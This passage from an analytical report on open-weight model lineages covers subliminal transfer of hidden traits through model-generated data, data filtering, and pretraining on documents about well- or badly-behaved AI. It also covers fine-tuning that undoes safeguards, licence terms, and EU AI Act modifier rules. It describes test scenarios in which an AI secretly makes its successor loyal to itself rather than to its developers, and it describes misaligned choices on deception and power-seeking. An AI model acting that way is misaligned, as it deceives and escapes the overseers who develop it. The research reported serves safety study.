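| Pythia, same random starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, same random starting weights, different pretraining text | 37% | 2.1 |
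| OLMo, different starting weights, same pretraining text | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

The preference passed at least sometimes in every row, even between models with nothing in common. But the median rise between copies of one model was about 44 times as large as between unrelated models for Pythia, and about four times as large for OLMo. The middle rows separate the effect of sharing random starting weights from that of sharing a pretrained ancestor. Sharing starting weights made a clear difference in Pythia and none in OLMo. Sharing an ancestor that had finished pretraining made the largest difference in both families.

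These figures are a limited guide to practice. The shares depend on which settings the researchers tried, and the strongest transfers between different Pythia models often came after such long training that the student's general language ability suffered. Some of the signal in these small models was also unusually crude. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with independent random draws that preserved only how often it used each number, the draws still passed on 40 to 92 per cent of the preference in Pythia, though only 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo. In Cloud and colleagues' earlier tests on GPT-4.1 nano, shuffling the numbers in a comparable way largely stopped the transfer.

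Tang and colleagues also experimented with snapshots of one model from different points in its pretraining, which offers some evidence about generations. In a version where the student learned from the teacher's probabilities, a very early snapshot could pass its preference to later ones, but later snapshots passed almost nothing back, even though their own preference was stronger. A model's ability to pass on a trait therefore develops separately from its ability to pick one up, and knowing that two models are related is not enough to predict how strongly either will affect the other.

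### When the data have meaning

In ordinary distillation, any capable student can learn from the meaning of the teacher's text. DeepSeek's distilled R1 models acquired R1's style of reasoning although they began as Qwen or Llama models. When Naseh and colleagues taught a Qwen model to repeat R1's position on Taiwan, the position appeared in the training examples, so anyone who read them could have removed it. Nobody could find and remove a preference for owls by reading a list of numbers.

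Filtering text is not a reliable safeguard between unrelated models either. Tang and colleagues cite two 2026 studies, by Draganov and colleagues and by Aden-Ali and colleagues, in which a preference passed between model families through ordinary prose that the researchers had filtered. Prose can express a preference in many more ways than digits can, including through tone and choice of subject.

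The hardest case to classify is a form of distillation in which the student writes text and the teacher supplies its probabilities for the next token at every position. The method suits open weights because anyone who has downloaded a model can get all of these probabilities. Tang and colleagues used it to pass on a preference for bears. The preference passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, including between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, and copies of the same model had no consistent advantage. In 13 of the pairs, the unrelated teacher passed on more of the preference than a teacher made from the student's own base did.

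This is weaker evidence against the importance of descent than it looks, because the student had access to the teacher's probabilities. The text contained no bears, but the probabilities showed directly how much more likely the teacher was to write "bear". When Tang and colleagues removed animal names from the calculation, transfer between copies of one Pythia model fell sharply but didn't disappear, while transfer from that model to a larger Pythia almost vanished. The unrelated students had therefore probably learned mainly from the probabilities of animal names, while the copies also picked up something else. The comparison covers few pairs of models, and Tang and colleagues warn that some tokens with related meanings may have remained.

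### How easily the effect disappears

Subliminal learning depends on details that a downstream developer might choose without much thought. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen model on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, using Qwen's standard introductory instruction. When tested with that instruction, the student mentioned wolves in up to 50 per cent of its answers, compared with 9 per cent before training. Without any instruction, it did so in about 13 per cent. When they trained a student under an instruction that called it ChatGPT, the rate was 98 per cent under that instruction and 1 per cent under Qwen's, so a developer who tested it only with Qwen's instruction would have missed the preference.

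How much training can change the model also matters. With LoRA, the preference for cats passed best at rank 8 and the preference for eagles at rank 64. The preference for dolphins did not pass at any rank, and Llama 3.1 showed no effect. The effect does not require LoRA. Tang and colleagues produced it in a small Pythia model by training all the weights with the simplest form of gradient descent, at a much higher learning rate than usual. Blank and colleagues had thought this optimizer could not produce the effect. Nief and colleagues had earlier called it an artifact of LoRA because it vanished when they trained all the weights. This disagreement is a reason to distrust any single negative result, including those between unrelated models.

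A trait's failure to pass between models can sometimes be predicted. Blank and colleagues found that preferences for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs did not pass in Qwen, and that adding the corresponding internal shift directly to the model did not produce those preferences either. A developer with open weights can test the effect of such a shift before training. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) compares 30 traits and also finds large differences in how well they pass, though related traits form consistent clusters.

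A student model can pick up another model's traits without copying its output. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) used a model with a given trait to score a student's answers, and rewarded the student according to the scores. They found that the trait transferred in 17 of 48 experimental designs, some of which involved only numbers. Developers who use one model to grade another may therefore have some of the same worries as those who use a model to write training data.

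### Influence after the branches separate

Two models derived from the same base can still change each other. Someone who makes a coding model from Qwen may use another person's Qwen derivative to generate training exercises, because it is free and already on their machine. If that derivative has a hidden fault, the coding model could acquire part of it, even from exercises that contain no sign of it. The recorded family tree would not show that one model had influenced the other.

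A child's outputs can also change a fresh copy of its parent, as happens when a researcher fine-tunes a teacher to have a trait and then trains a copy of the original model on the teacher's outputs. The algebra above also implies that training a child on its parent's outputs pulls it back towards the parent. Microsoft retrained R1 partly on answers that R1 had drafted, which may have helped to preserve R1's habits in MAI-DS-R1, though this is a guess.

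Human families have no equivalent of this transmission. Parents influence children through speech and example, which would also affect a neighbour's child, and a girl does not pick up her brother's taste in animals by reading his list of random numbers. The upbringing metaphor leaves this route out. A developer guided by it would look at what the training material teaches, but anyone retraining an open-weight model also needs to know which model wrote the material and whether the two models share a base. The web page for a derivative model often omits both facts.

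However, models with a common ancestor do not necessarily share values. Perplexity's R1-1776 and Huawei's DeepSeek-R1-Safe came from the same weights but handle Chinese politics in opposite ways. A trait can pass between two models only when someone uses one to help train the other. Even then, the trait may be a quirk that one developer added recently and that no other model in the family has.

Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* that similar failures in several descendants do not prove that the failure was passed on, and that finding the route requires records of where the data came from and independent tests of each descendant. Two models built from the same base may share a fault because they inherited it from the base, or because their developers trained them on the same popular data set. The laboratory studies could distinguish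 these explanations because the researchers had created the trait themselves and knew which models had it. This is seldom the case with a derivative published by a stranger.

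## Values set during pretraining, and how long they last

The original developer has the advantage of training first, and on far more text, than anyone who retrains its model later. Pretraining even a small research model can take 550 billion tokens, while many of the fine-tunes described so far used a few thousand examples. If values from pretraining were hard to remove, a developer could pass them on to descendants it will never see.

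### Raising a model from the first token

Aydin and colleagues proposed "model raising" for roughly this purpose. They object that developers build a capable model first and add values afterwards, which they compare to putting lipstick on a pig. They argue that values added this way are easily lost. They would instead rewrite the pretraining text, with four main components.

With first-person framing, the model would read "Today I'm reading *Moby Dick*" before the novel's opening line. All its text would come through the same "I", which might then become its default role. To add lived experience, a lesson on forestry would come from a kind grandfather who also talks about stewardship, rather than from an encyclopedia entry. Simulated social interaction would add scripted conversations in which the "I" is a student, a friend or a relative. The material would start with simple definitions of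 honesty, move on to historical cases of corruption, and end with dilemmas in medicine or journalism. An existing language model would rewrite the training text in this form.

The proposal depends on skills and values being entangled. If a model learns both from the same sentences, trying to remove the values later should also damage the skills, which would deter downstream developers, who want the skills. DeepSeek-R1 had no such protection, since three groups changed its political answers and reported little loss in reasoning.

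Aydin and colleagues report no experiment and describe their aim as offering food for thought. One reason to doubt the proposal is that the frame leaves most of the text unchanged. A model that reads *Moby Dick* with an added first-person frame still has to predict what Captain Ahab says next, so it may well learn to play Ahab as readily as before. Rewriting every page as a lesson would change more but cost much more.

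### Values that someone can inspect

Drechsler and Plump (2026), in *Formal Raising*, object that model raising leaves open how anyone could inspect or check the values it conveys. They would write selected values as explicit properties that a program can test, each with a priority. Let $v_i(a)$ be 1 if action $a$ violates property $i$ and 0 otherwise. For each priority level $\Pi$, the program counts the violations:

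$$V_\Pi(a) = \sum_{i:\,\pi_i = \Pi} v_i(a)$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the priority of property $i$. The program compares two actions at the highest priority level where their violations differ and selects the one with fewer violations. If an attacker asks where someone is, telling the truth violates the protection of life (priority 100), while lying violates truthfulness (priority 50). The program therefore selects lying, although nobody wrote an exception for attackers. If two actions have the same violations at every level, it reports a tie. Strict rules, such as a ban on discrimination, override all the priorities.

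Drechsler and Plump's demonstration is a short C program whose input already specifies which actions endanger life or deceive someone. They accept that any guarantee depends on this description being correct, and that verifying the internals of an arbitrary language model is currently unrealistic.

If the checking program runs alongside the model, people who download the open weights can leave it out, as they left behind the filter in DeepSeek's app. Drechsler and Plump would also use the program's results to generate training examples, but values learned that way would be no better guaranteed than any others in the weights. The written list of properties would still be useful, because a stranger could test a derivative against it and see what had changed.

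### Knowledge that was never there

The best evidence that anything from pretraining resists later training concerns knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained several models with 6.9 billion weights each. For some models, they first removed text on areas of biology that could be relevant to weapons. The strictest filter used keywords and removed 8.4 per cent of the pretraining documents. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered model on a test of the missing subject and about as well on unrelated tests.

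The researchers then trained the filtered models on the missing subject. The models still substantially resisted learning it after 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens, whereas safeguards added after pretraining typically fail within a few hundred steps. O'Brien and colleagues also retrained the models on ordinary encyclopedia text. This quickly undid a leading post-training safeguard but left the filtered models' scores on the missing subject unchanged. The encyclopedia result matters more for most lineages, because most people who retrain a model are not trying to undo anything.

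The retraining is still small, at 300 million tokens, or about 1/1,800 of what the models were pretrained on. O'Brien and colleagues concede this, and add that anyone able to run a hundred steps could probably run thousands. They expect collecting good text on the missing subject to be harder.

Filtering does not give the models better values. When the researchers put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models used it and answered well. A model that was unwilling to help with weapons would decline even with the passage in the prompt. Lack of knowledge limits what a model can do unaided but doesn't affect what it will do for someone who supplies the facts.

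O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering pretraining data works for knowledge but not for tendencies such as rudeness or compliance with harmful requests. A precise scientific fact appears in a small share of documents, which a developer can remove. Tendencies don't require precise knowledge, and a model can learn them from text all over the internet. Earlier researchers had filtered toxic text out of pretraining data and found that, after safety training, their models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. When O'Brien and colleagues tested a set of these models, the filtered versions were not consistently more resistant to fine-tuning.

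A fine-tuner has to supply any knowledge the model is missing, but to change a tendency, they only have to make the model favour one response it can already give over another. In principle, picking one of eight familiar responses takes three bits of information, while specifying a thousand unfamiliar yes-or-no facts takes a thousand bits.

A later review, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), also finds that filtering out whole fields of science gives durable protection, while filtering for simple tendencies or narrow scientific topics does not. The two works share several authors, so the review is not independent confirmation. It also mentions an ineffective attempt to filter the data for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model.

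### Adding text about well-behaved AI

If removing bad examples does little to change a model's tendencies, adding good ones might do more. Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), using models the same size as O'Brien and colleagues'. They generated documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations, including research papers, news articles and film summaries. In one set the AI behaves well, often after considering the alternative, and in the other it behaves badly. Each set made up about one per cent of a model's pretraining text.

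The test had 4,174 scenarios with two options each. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can either follow its developers' goals or secretly make the successor loyal to its own. The generated documents covered 2,671 scenarios, and the researchers kept the other 1,503 out of the training text. All the models then received the same post-training, first on about 2.15 million conversations and then on pairs of better and worse answers.

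The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option, in per cent. The last two columns cover only the scenarios that the generated documents dealt with. In the final column, the model also had an instruction that described it as a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant.

| Pretraining text about AI | Pretrained, covered scenarios | Pretrained, new scenarios | Post-trained, no such instruction | Post-trained, with the instruction |
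|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary internet text | 44.7 | 39.6 | 34.9 | 33.5 |
| Most of it removed | 30.9 | 21.7 | 30.8 | 27.7 |
| Bad examples added throughout | 50.8 | 40.1 | 26.9 | 20.9 |
| Good examples added throughout | 9.2 | 5.9 | 13.2 | 9.3 |
| Bad examples added at the end | 73.5 | 67.9 | 45.7 | 42.6 |
| Good examples added at the end | 0.9 | 0.6 | 15.2 | 9.4 |

The headline result, a fall from 45 to 9 per cent, compares models before post-training. Post-training narrowed the gap between the ordinary model and the one with good examples throughout from about 36 points to 22, or 24 with the instruction, so roughly three fifths to two thirds of the advantage survived. Results were similar on scenarios outside the training text, so the model had not simply memorized the right answers.

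Post-training made the models pretrained on good examples do slightly worse when tested without the instruction. Tice and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the post-training conversations, which taught the models to handle toxic or dangerous requests, and the test scenarios, which concerned deception and power-seeking. A downstream developer training a model for an unrelated purpose might unintentionally weaken its values in the same way.

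A model that read the bad examples throughout pretraining started out worse than the ordinary model but ended up better after post-training, choosing the misaligned option 27 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training can correct a behaviour more easily when the model has seen a lot of it. But when the bad examples came only at the end of pretraining, the harm lasted. A developer therefore cannot assume that a model's descendants will behave more like the examples in its pretraining text.

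These numbers have several limitations. The researchers generated about 2,800 good documents for each covered scenario, which is close to teaching to the test. One model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote both sets of questions, so the new scenarios may closely resemble the covered ones. Choosing between two options is also much easier than behaving well over a long task. Cost limited the researchers to one pretraining run per condition.

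The effect was also narrow. Before post-training, the good examples lowered scores for Machiavellianism and psychopathy on a personality test but hardly affected traits such as extraversion. Post-training removed most of the personality effects. Tice and colleagues report that the gains persisted through further harmless retraining, but that the good examples did not prevent emergent misalignment.

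In a side experiment directly relevant to model raising, they replaced short factual documents with fiction, including public-domain novels such as *Huckleberry Finn* rewritten to give the hero a steadfast AI companion. The stories did much worse than documents that described an AI's choices directly. This may be because most of each story concerned plot and scenery, or because few of the stories involved the kind of decision in the test. The stories were not first-person lessons, so the result does not refute Aydin and colleagues, but it is the closest thing yet to a test of lived experience as training data.

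### The compression argument

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, give a general reason to expect the effects of pretraining to outlast those of later training. Their argument starts from the equivalence between prediction and compression. A program that predicts text well can also store it in little space, because it can give short codes to likely tokens and long codes to unlikely ones. A token that the model gives a probability of one half takes one bit, and a token at 1 in 1,024 takes ten. Apart from the base of the logarithm, the total number of bits for a text is the sum that pretraining minimizes.

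Ji and colleagues then treat a trained model as a compressor with limited room that has to store several collections of text at once. Let $D_1$ be the large pretraining collection and $D_2$ the much smaller one for post-training. Someone now adds a little new text. The model has to make room, so its predictions fit both older collections less well. If $\Delta_i$ is the growth in the mismatch between the model's predictions and collection $i$, their result is that, up to a constant factor,

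$$|D_1|\,\Delta_1 \approx |D_2|\,\Delta_2$$

Later fine-tuning erodes what a model learned from the smaller collection faster, in proportion to how much smaller it is. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the weaker one stretches further under the same pull. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, pretraining used roughly 140 times as many tokens as the conversations did. The formula implies that later fine-tuning would erode what the model learned from the conversations about 140 times as fast as what it learned in pretraining.

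To test this, Ji and colleagues saved copies of a model at successive points in its fine-tuning. They trained each later copy on an earlier copy's answers, and each earlier copy on a later one's. Training back toward an earlier copy produced a lower training loss than training forward toward a later one in all 27 comparisons, which covered two sizes of Llama 2, one Llama 3 model and three data sets. But some of the differences were tiny, and the two directions used different texts, one of which may have been easier to predict.

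In a second experiment, the researchers looked for a rebound. They trained models on up to 10,000 examples of safe conversation or positive film reviews, then on up to 2,000 examples of the opposite. The more safe or positive examples a model had been trained on, the faster it declined at first and the worse it became before levelling off. The effect grew with size in Qwen models of 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights, and with the amount of pretraining in TinyLlama, a small open model.

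The formula ignores the order of training, because it treats all the collections as if the model stored them together. Tice and colleagues' results show that order matters. Half a billion tokens of good examples at the end of pretraining cut misaligned choices to 1 per cent, while eleven times as many spread throughout pretraining cut them only to 9 per cent. A theory based on quantity alone would predict the opposite. Post-training then raised the first figure by 14 points and the second by only 4, as Ji and colleagues' account would suggest, so the two models ended up making misaligned choices about equally often.

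Models also don't always revert to the behavior they learned in pretraining. The quantized copy of R1-1776 that refused to discuss Tiananmen Square had reverted to the behavior it learned from DeepSeek's distillation, not to that of the more forthcoming Llama model Meta had trained, even though DeepSeek's distillation used far less data than Meta's pretraining.

Ji and colleagues' argument counts against relying on post-training to set a model's values, and may favour starting in pretraining. But it concerns the influence of the pretraining data as a whole. Tice and colleagues' good examples made up one per cent of their pretraining data, about 5.5 billion tokens, which is only slightly more than the conversations used in post-training. It isn't clear that the influence of so small a part would last as well as that of the whole.

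### How far post-training moves values

Other measurements suggest that post-training changes models more than the lipstick comparison implies. Comparing Han and Takahashi's averages for the Llama-3.2-1B family with and without the pretrained model shows that it was about 17 points worse than Meta's post-trained version at refusing harmful requests and about 34 points worse at refusing to help with cyberattacks. Each test began with an instruction to refuse, and some of the gap may be because the pretrained model understood that instruction less well. Liu and colleagues' training on single values also moved the smaller Qwen model about a third of the available distance.

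Tice and colleagues also gave their scenarios to three finished models of similar size from other developers. Without the instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, Llama-2 7B chose the misaligned option 44 per cent of the time, OLMo-2 7B 17 per cent and OLMo-3 7B 15 per cent. The OLMo rates were close to those of the models pretrained on good examples, although the OLMo models are not known to have been trained on anything equivalent.

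That may be a success for post-training, but similar post-training data evidently produces different results in different base models. Tice and colleagues took most of their post-training data from OLMo-3's recipe, yet their ordinary model still scored 35 per cent. OLMo-3 had an additional stage of reinforcement learning, different pretraining and much better general abilities, any of which could explain the difference.

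Llama-2's score fell from 44 to 19 per cent when the one-sentence instruction was present, about as large a change as the good examples had produced in Tice and colleagues' own post-trained model. Anyone who runs an open-weight model decides whether to include that instruction and how to word it.

*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite view. The researchers put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and compared the answers with those of about 95,000 people in the World Values Survey, an international poll. The models clustered in a much narrower region than the people, and most were further from their closest country than any two countries were from each other. The researchers conclude that models have a rigid core of values that instruction tuning and safety training do not overwrite.

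The survey is good evidence that models resemble each other, but weaker evidence about when they acquired their values. Zhang and colleagues attribute the clustering to current alignment practices, and if they are right, post-training helped create the core. Some of their evidence for rigidity comes from a task in which GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 had to predict which emoji went with a tweet. The models often repeated the same wrong answer, but that is weak evidence about moral values. Zhang and colleagues also recommend changing the weights, with LoRA or fuller retraining, for values that prompts cannot shift, which implies that the core is easier to change through training than through instructions.

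### Which traits last

Missing knowledge has survived the most demanding test. O'Brien and colleagues trained a model on 300 million tokens meant to fill a gap in its knowledge, and the gap remained. The tendency to choose well in AI scenarios survived more text, about four billion tokens of conversation in Tice and colleagues' post-training, but those conversations were about other things and weren't meant to make the model choose badly. The two results therefore don't show that a good tendency is more durable than a gap in knowledge, and the failure to prevent emergent misalignment suggests it is less durable.

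General personality faded under the same conversations, but the scenario choices partly survived. Values from post-training seem even weaker when someone trains against them. Ji and colleagues reversed some of these values with a few hundred to a couple of thousand examples, and Perplexity changed R1's political answers with 40,000 prompts.

The largest unknown is how model size affects these results. O'Brien and colleagues and Tice and colleagues worked with models of 6.9 billion weights, and Ji and colleagues used models of at most 13 billion. If rebound keeps growing with size, values from pretraining should be harder to change in the largest open models. Perplexity and Microsoft readily changed R1, which has 671 billion weights, but they mostly changed a habit from later training, so R1 is not a test of values from pretraining.

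For now, a developer can reasonably hope to influence how a model's descendants behave by default after ordinary retraining by people with other aims, but it cannot expect to stop someone who sets out to change the model. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that developers can only make harmful changes take more work.

### The cost of success

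A method for making values last would work on bad values too. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that people with harmful aims could use any technique for shaping a model's values, and their own bad examples, added late, left the model 11 points worse than the ordinary one after post-training. If DeepSeek had been able to make R1's silence about Tiananmen Square as durable as a gap in its knowledge of biology, Perplexity and Microsoft would have had far more trouble training R1's descendants to answer questions about it. Honest mistakes would last as well. A developer that noticed a fault after release could correct its next model but not the copies already in circulation, and their holders would find the fault harder to train away.

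Legitimate users would also have less freedom. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed many harmless documents along with the worrying ones, so a vaccine laboratory that fine-tuned the model would start with the same gaps in its knowledge as everyone else. The laboratory could supply its own papers in the prompt, as could a malicious user, because the filter doesn't stop the model from using information it is given there. There may be no such workaround for values that last through fine-tuning, which would be a problem for a school that wants a derivative more protective of its users, or a theatre company that wants one that writes convincing villains.

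Aydin and colleagues recognize that a raised model might not adapt easily to very different purposes, and that customers may prefer a neutral base. They answer that a model without built-in values is more like a loose gun than a neutral platform. They have a point, since pretraining text always carries some values, but this doesn't establish that the first developer's choices should be hard for everyone else to revise.

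Drechsler and Plump observe that priorities differ between cultures, legal systems and organizations. Under their scheme, an institution that ranked privacy higher would change a number in a list. Aydin and colleagues instead want values that nobody can remove without breaking the model. A company that keeps its weights private could combine the two approaches by fixing its model's values for the public and adjusting them for customers it trusts. Once the weights are public, everyone gets the same file, and anything that protects the model from being corrupted also makes its mistakes hard to fix.

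## How licences, pre-release tests and laws divide responsibility

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot control the copies, but it can attach conditions to them. Under Meta's licence for Llama 3.1, anyone who distributes a model built from Llama must begin its name with "Llama" and display the words "Built with Llama" on a related website, product or document. The naming rule also covers models trained on Llama's outputs, including distilled models that contain none of Llama's weights.

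DeepSeek named one of its distilled models DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B. Meta's licence for the underlying Llama 3.3 model requires the names of such derivatives to begin with "Llama", so this name breaks the rule unless Meta agreed to something else. Readers can still see from the name where the weights came from, which isn't possible with many derivatives.

Meta's licence gives Meta credit for Llama's descendants, which must carry the Llama name, but leaves much of the legal risk with the people who make them. Meta offers the weights as they are, without guarantees, and users agree to compensate it if their use of Llama leads someone else to sue. This arrangement seems one-sided, though it is easier to justify because Meta gives the weights away.

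Other licences pass restrictions on use from one generation to the next. BigScience, a research collaboration, released its BLOOM language model in 2022 under a Responsible AI Licence, or RAIL, which forbids, among other things, using the model to give medical advice or interpret medical results. Anyone who passes on BLOOM or a derivative must bind the next user to the same restrictions. Derivatives include models trained on BLOOM's outputs to behave like BLOOM. A clinic that trained a model this way could not use it to interpret blood tests, even if the model did so accurately.

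Google's terms for Gemma 3 define derivatives in much the same way, and also require distributors to write Google's restrictions into their own agreements with users. One restriction forbids passing off generated text as a person's work to deceive others. Such terms reach later users only if each distributor copies them, and many uploaders already relabel Gemma derivatives with a more permissive licence.

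The restrictions also apply to how people use a model rather than to its values. Someone could probably retrain Gemma to be cynical and partisan, and publish the result, without breaking Google's terms. In the clearest cases so far, the developers imposed no such restrictions. Mistral AI released Mistral-7B under Apache-2.0. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which gave Perplexity and Huawei the same permission to retrain it in opposite directions.

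### Composer 2 and its unnamed base

In March 2026 Cursor, an American company that makes a coding tool, released a model called Composer 2. According to VibecodedThis' *Cursor's Composer 2 Is Built on Kimi K2.5*, Cursor attributed the model's performance to "our first continued pretraining run" and reinforcement learning. Continued pretraining starts from an existing model, which Cursor did not name. Users then spotted references to Kimi and pressed for an explanation. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), Cursor confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

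Kimi K2.5 comes with a modified MIT licence. Digital Applied's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) reports that the added clause requires attribution above thresholds of 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. *What Cursor Didn't Say About Composer 2*, a post on a developer's personal site, explains that products above either threshold must prominently display "Kimi K2.5" in their user interface. Cursor had announced more than $1 billion in annualized revenue the previous November, or over $80 million a month, and its interface mentioned only Composer 2.

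Moonshot defended Cursor over what had looked like a plain breach. According to Best AI Tools, a website that covers AI products, Moonshot described an authorized commercial partnership arranged through the hosting company Fireworks AI and said it was proud of Kimi's role. If that partnership had its own terms, the display clause may not have applied. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger still called the omission a miss and said the company would name the base model more clearly in future.

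Moonshot's permission may settle the legal question, but not who deserves credit. Simon Willison, a developer who writes about AI, called deliberately hiding a base model "disrespectful of the researchers who created that model", according to VibecodedThis. Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice-president of developer education, said that only about a quarter of the computing power behind the final model went into the base. That share is a poor guide to what each company contributed, because a base can supply most of a model's general knowledge even if later training uses more computing power. Cursor also had an interest in a measure that favoured its own work.

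Users also have a practical reason to want to know which base a model was built on, since hidden traits pass most easily between models that share a base. Composer 2.5, which Cursor released in May, also descends from Kimi K2.5. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* names the base but lists the additional pretraining among the undisclosed details.

### OpenAI's rehearsal of a hostile retraining

Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tried to find out how dangerous their descendants could be. Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI acted as a hostile downstream developer might, retraining gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cyberattacks.

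OpenAI compared the retrained gpt-oss with o3, its closed model, and with open-weight models from other developers, including DeepSeek. The retrained model did worse than o3, which OpenAI had already placed below the "High" level of risk in its safety policy. Compared with the other open-weight models, it might have slightly increased biological capability, but it did not substantially advance what was already available. OpenAI counted these results in favour of release.

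Most developers leave descendants to the people who make them, but OpenAI investigated them at its own expense. Its test measured only what a descendant could do, in two areas. It did not measure how easily someone could turn gpt-oss into a model that flatters its users or lies to them, so a developer worried about those traits would need a different test.

Comparing a new model with other open-weight models is a reasonable way to judge how much its release adds to what malicious people can already download. But if every developer compares its new model with the last one somebody else released, many slight increases could add up to a large one without any developer finding a reason to stop.

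The estimate also dates from August 2025, and copies of gpt-oss will still exist when it is out of date. If retraining techniques improve, the worst descendant of gpt-oss may become more capable than the one OpenAI made. Casper and colleagues contrast gpt-oss with GPT-4o, a closed model. In April 2025, OpenAI returned GPT-4o to an earlier version after outside testers found that an update had made it excessively flattering and apt to encourage self-harm. OpenAI could not do that with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

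Wallace and colleagues hoped other developers would use their approach. It is unclear how many have done so for the open-weight models of 2026. Casper and colleagues consider evaluations under tampering necessary for judging the risk from downstream changes, but list them among the field's open problems, which suggests that such evaluations were not yet routine.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

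The European Union's AI Act puts the duties for general-purpose models on the "provider", roughly whoever develops a model and places it on the market under their own name. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) points out that two provisions, read together, support treating someone who markets a modified model as a provider. But the Act doesn't specify how large the modification has to be.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer an answer. A modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk is significant. Systemic risk means the large-scale danger that the Act associates with the most advanced models. As an indicative test, the Commission compares the computing power used for the modification, $C_{\text{mod}}$, with the amount used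 to train the original:

$$C_{\text{mod}} > \tfrac{1}{3}\,C_{\text{orig}}$$

Modifiers above this threshold have to document what they changed, adopt a copyright policy for the data they added and publish a summary of that data. They don't have to document the original model. If the original counts as a systemic-risk model, they must also assess and reduce the new model's risks and notify the Commission.

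The Commission argues that the original provider of a systemic-risk model cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification would alter systemic risk, so the modifier should take over responsibility. This suggests that the original provider should foresee some of what modifications below the threshold could do, although the guidelines do not specify how much.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to restrict access to models and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

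The modifier rule appears unchanged so far in 2026. The European Commission still included it in answers to common questions in late April. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists the Digital Omnibus amendments that took effect in July, and none of those listed affects the rule. The rule may be reviewed. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) mentions an internal note that includes a review of compute thresholds among the year's priorities, though this could mean the separate threshold for systemic risk.

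### The rule applied to R1

The usual estimate of training compute is six operations for each weight in use and each token of text: $C \approx 6ND$, where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of tokens. DeepSeek-V3, the model under R1, uses only about 37 billion of its weights for any one token, and DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. So

$$C_{\text{orig}} \approx 6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}$$

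and a third of that is about $1.1 \times 10^{24}$ operations.

Microsoft retrained R1 into MAI-DS-R1 with about 460,000 examples. Suppose that each had 2,000 tokens, including the written reasoning:

$$C_{\text{mod}} \approx 6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (460{,}000 \times 2{,}000) \approx 2.0 \times 10^{20}$$

This is less than one five-thousandth of the threshold. Even if the examples were ten times as long as assumed, the retraining would still use less than one five-hundredth of the threshold. The Commission also counts the computing power used to generate training data that isn't public. If a model of R1's size generated every answer once, that would add only about a third, because generating a token takes roughly two operations per weight, while training on it takes about six.

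Retraining leaves the number of weights unchanged, so the rule in effect compares numbers of training tokens. Someone retraining R1 would become a provider only after training it on about 4.9 trillion tokens, or 2.5 billion examples of the assumed length. Microsoft used less than one five-thousandth of that and reversed R1's behaviour on a class of political questions.

If MAI-DS-R1 falls below the threshold, the rules for general-purpose models don't require anyone to document what changed. Microsoft voluntarily published a fair amount about its data. If Perplexity's retraining had made it a provider, it would have had to publish a summary of the undisclosed material it used to create R1-1776, because the Act's exemptions for open-source models don't cover the data summary.

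Compute may not be the only obstacle, because the underlying test covers a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk but not its values. R1 and MAI-DS-R1 have much the same abilities, so an official who ignored the compute test and assessed the case individually could still decide that nothing significant had changed. But the Commission also cites an older principle from EU product law, under which an overhaul meant to change a product's original performance, purpose or type may create a new product. Microsoft's retraining fits that description better than it fits the compute test.

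The rules also depend on who does the training. The Commission currently treats all versions that one provider makes from the same large pretraining run as a single model, whatever their names. DeepSeek-V3 and R1 therefore count as one model, even though DeepSeek's later training turned a general chatbot into a reasoning model. A developer that distils a model, training it on the outputs of another, doesn't have to count the computing power used to train the teacher model, but the Llama, Gemma and RAIL terms can extend to the student model.

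The threshold also depends, oddly, on how much the original developer discloses. If the modifier can neither know nor estimate the original training compute, and the base is not a systemic-risk model, the threshold drops to a third of $10^{23}$ operations. For a model of DeepSeek-V3's size, that is about 33 times lower than the ordinary threshold. Two developers could therefore make identical changes to similar models, and only one could become a provider because the developer of its base model had published less. MAI-DS-R1 would still fall below the lower threshold by a factor of about 160.

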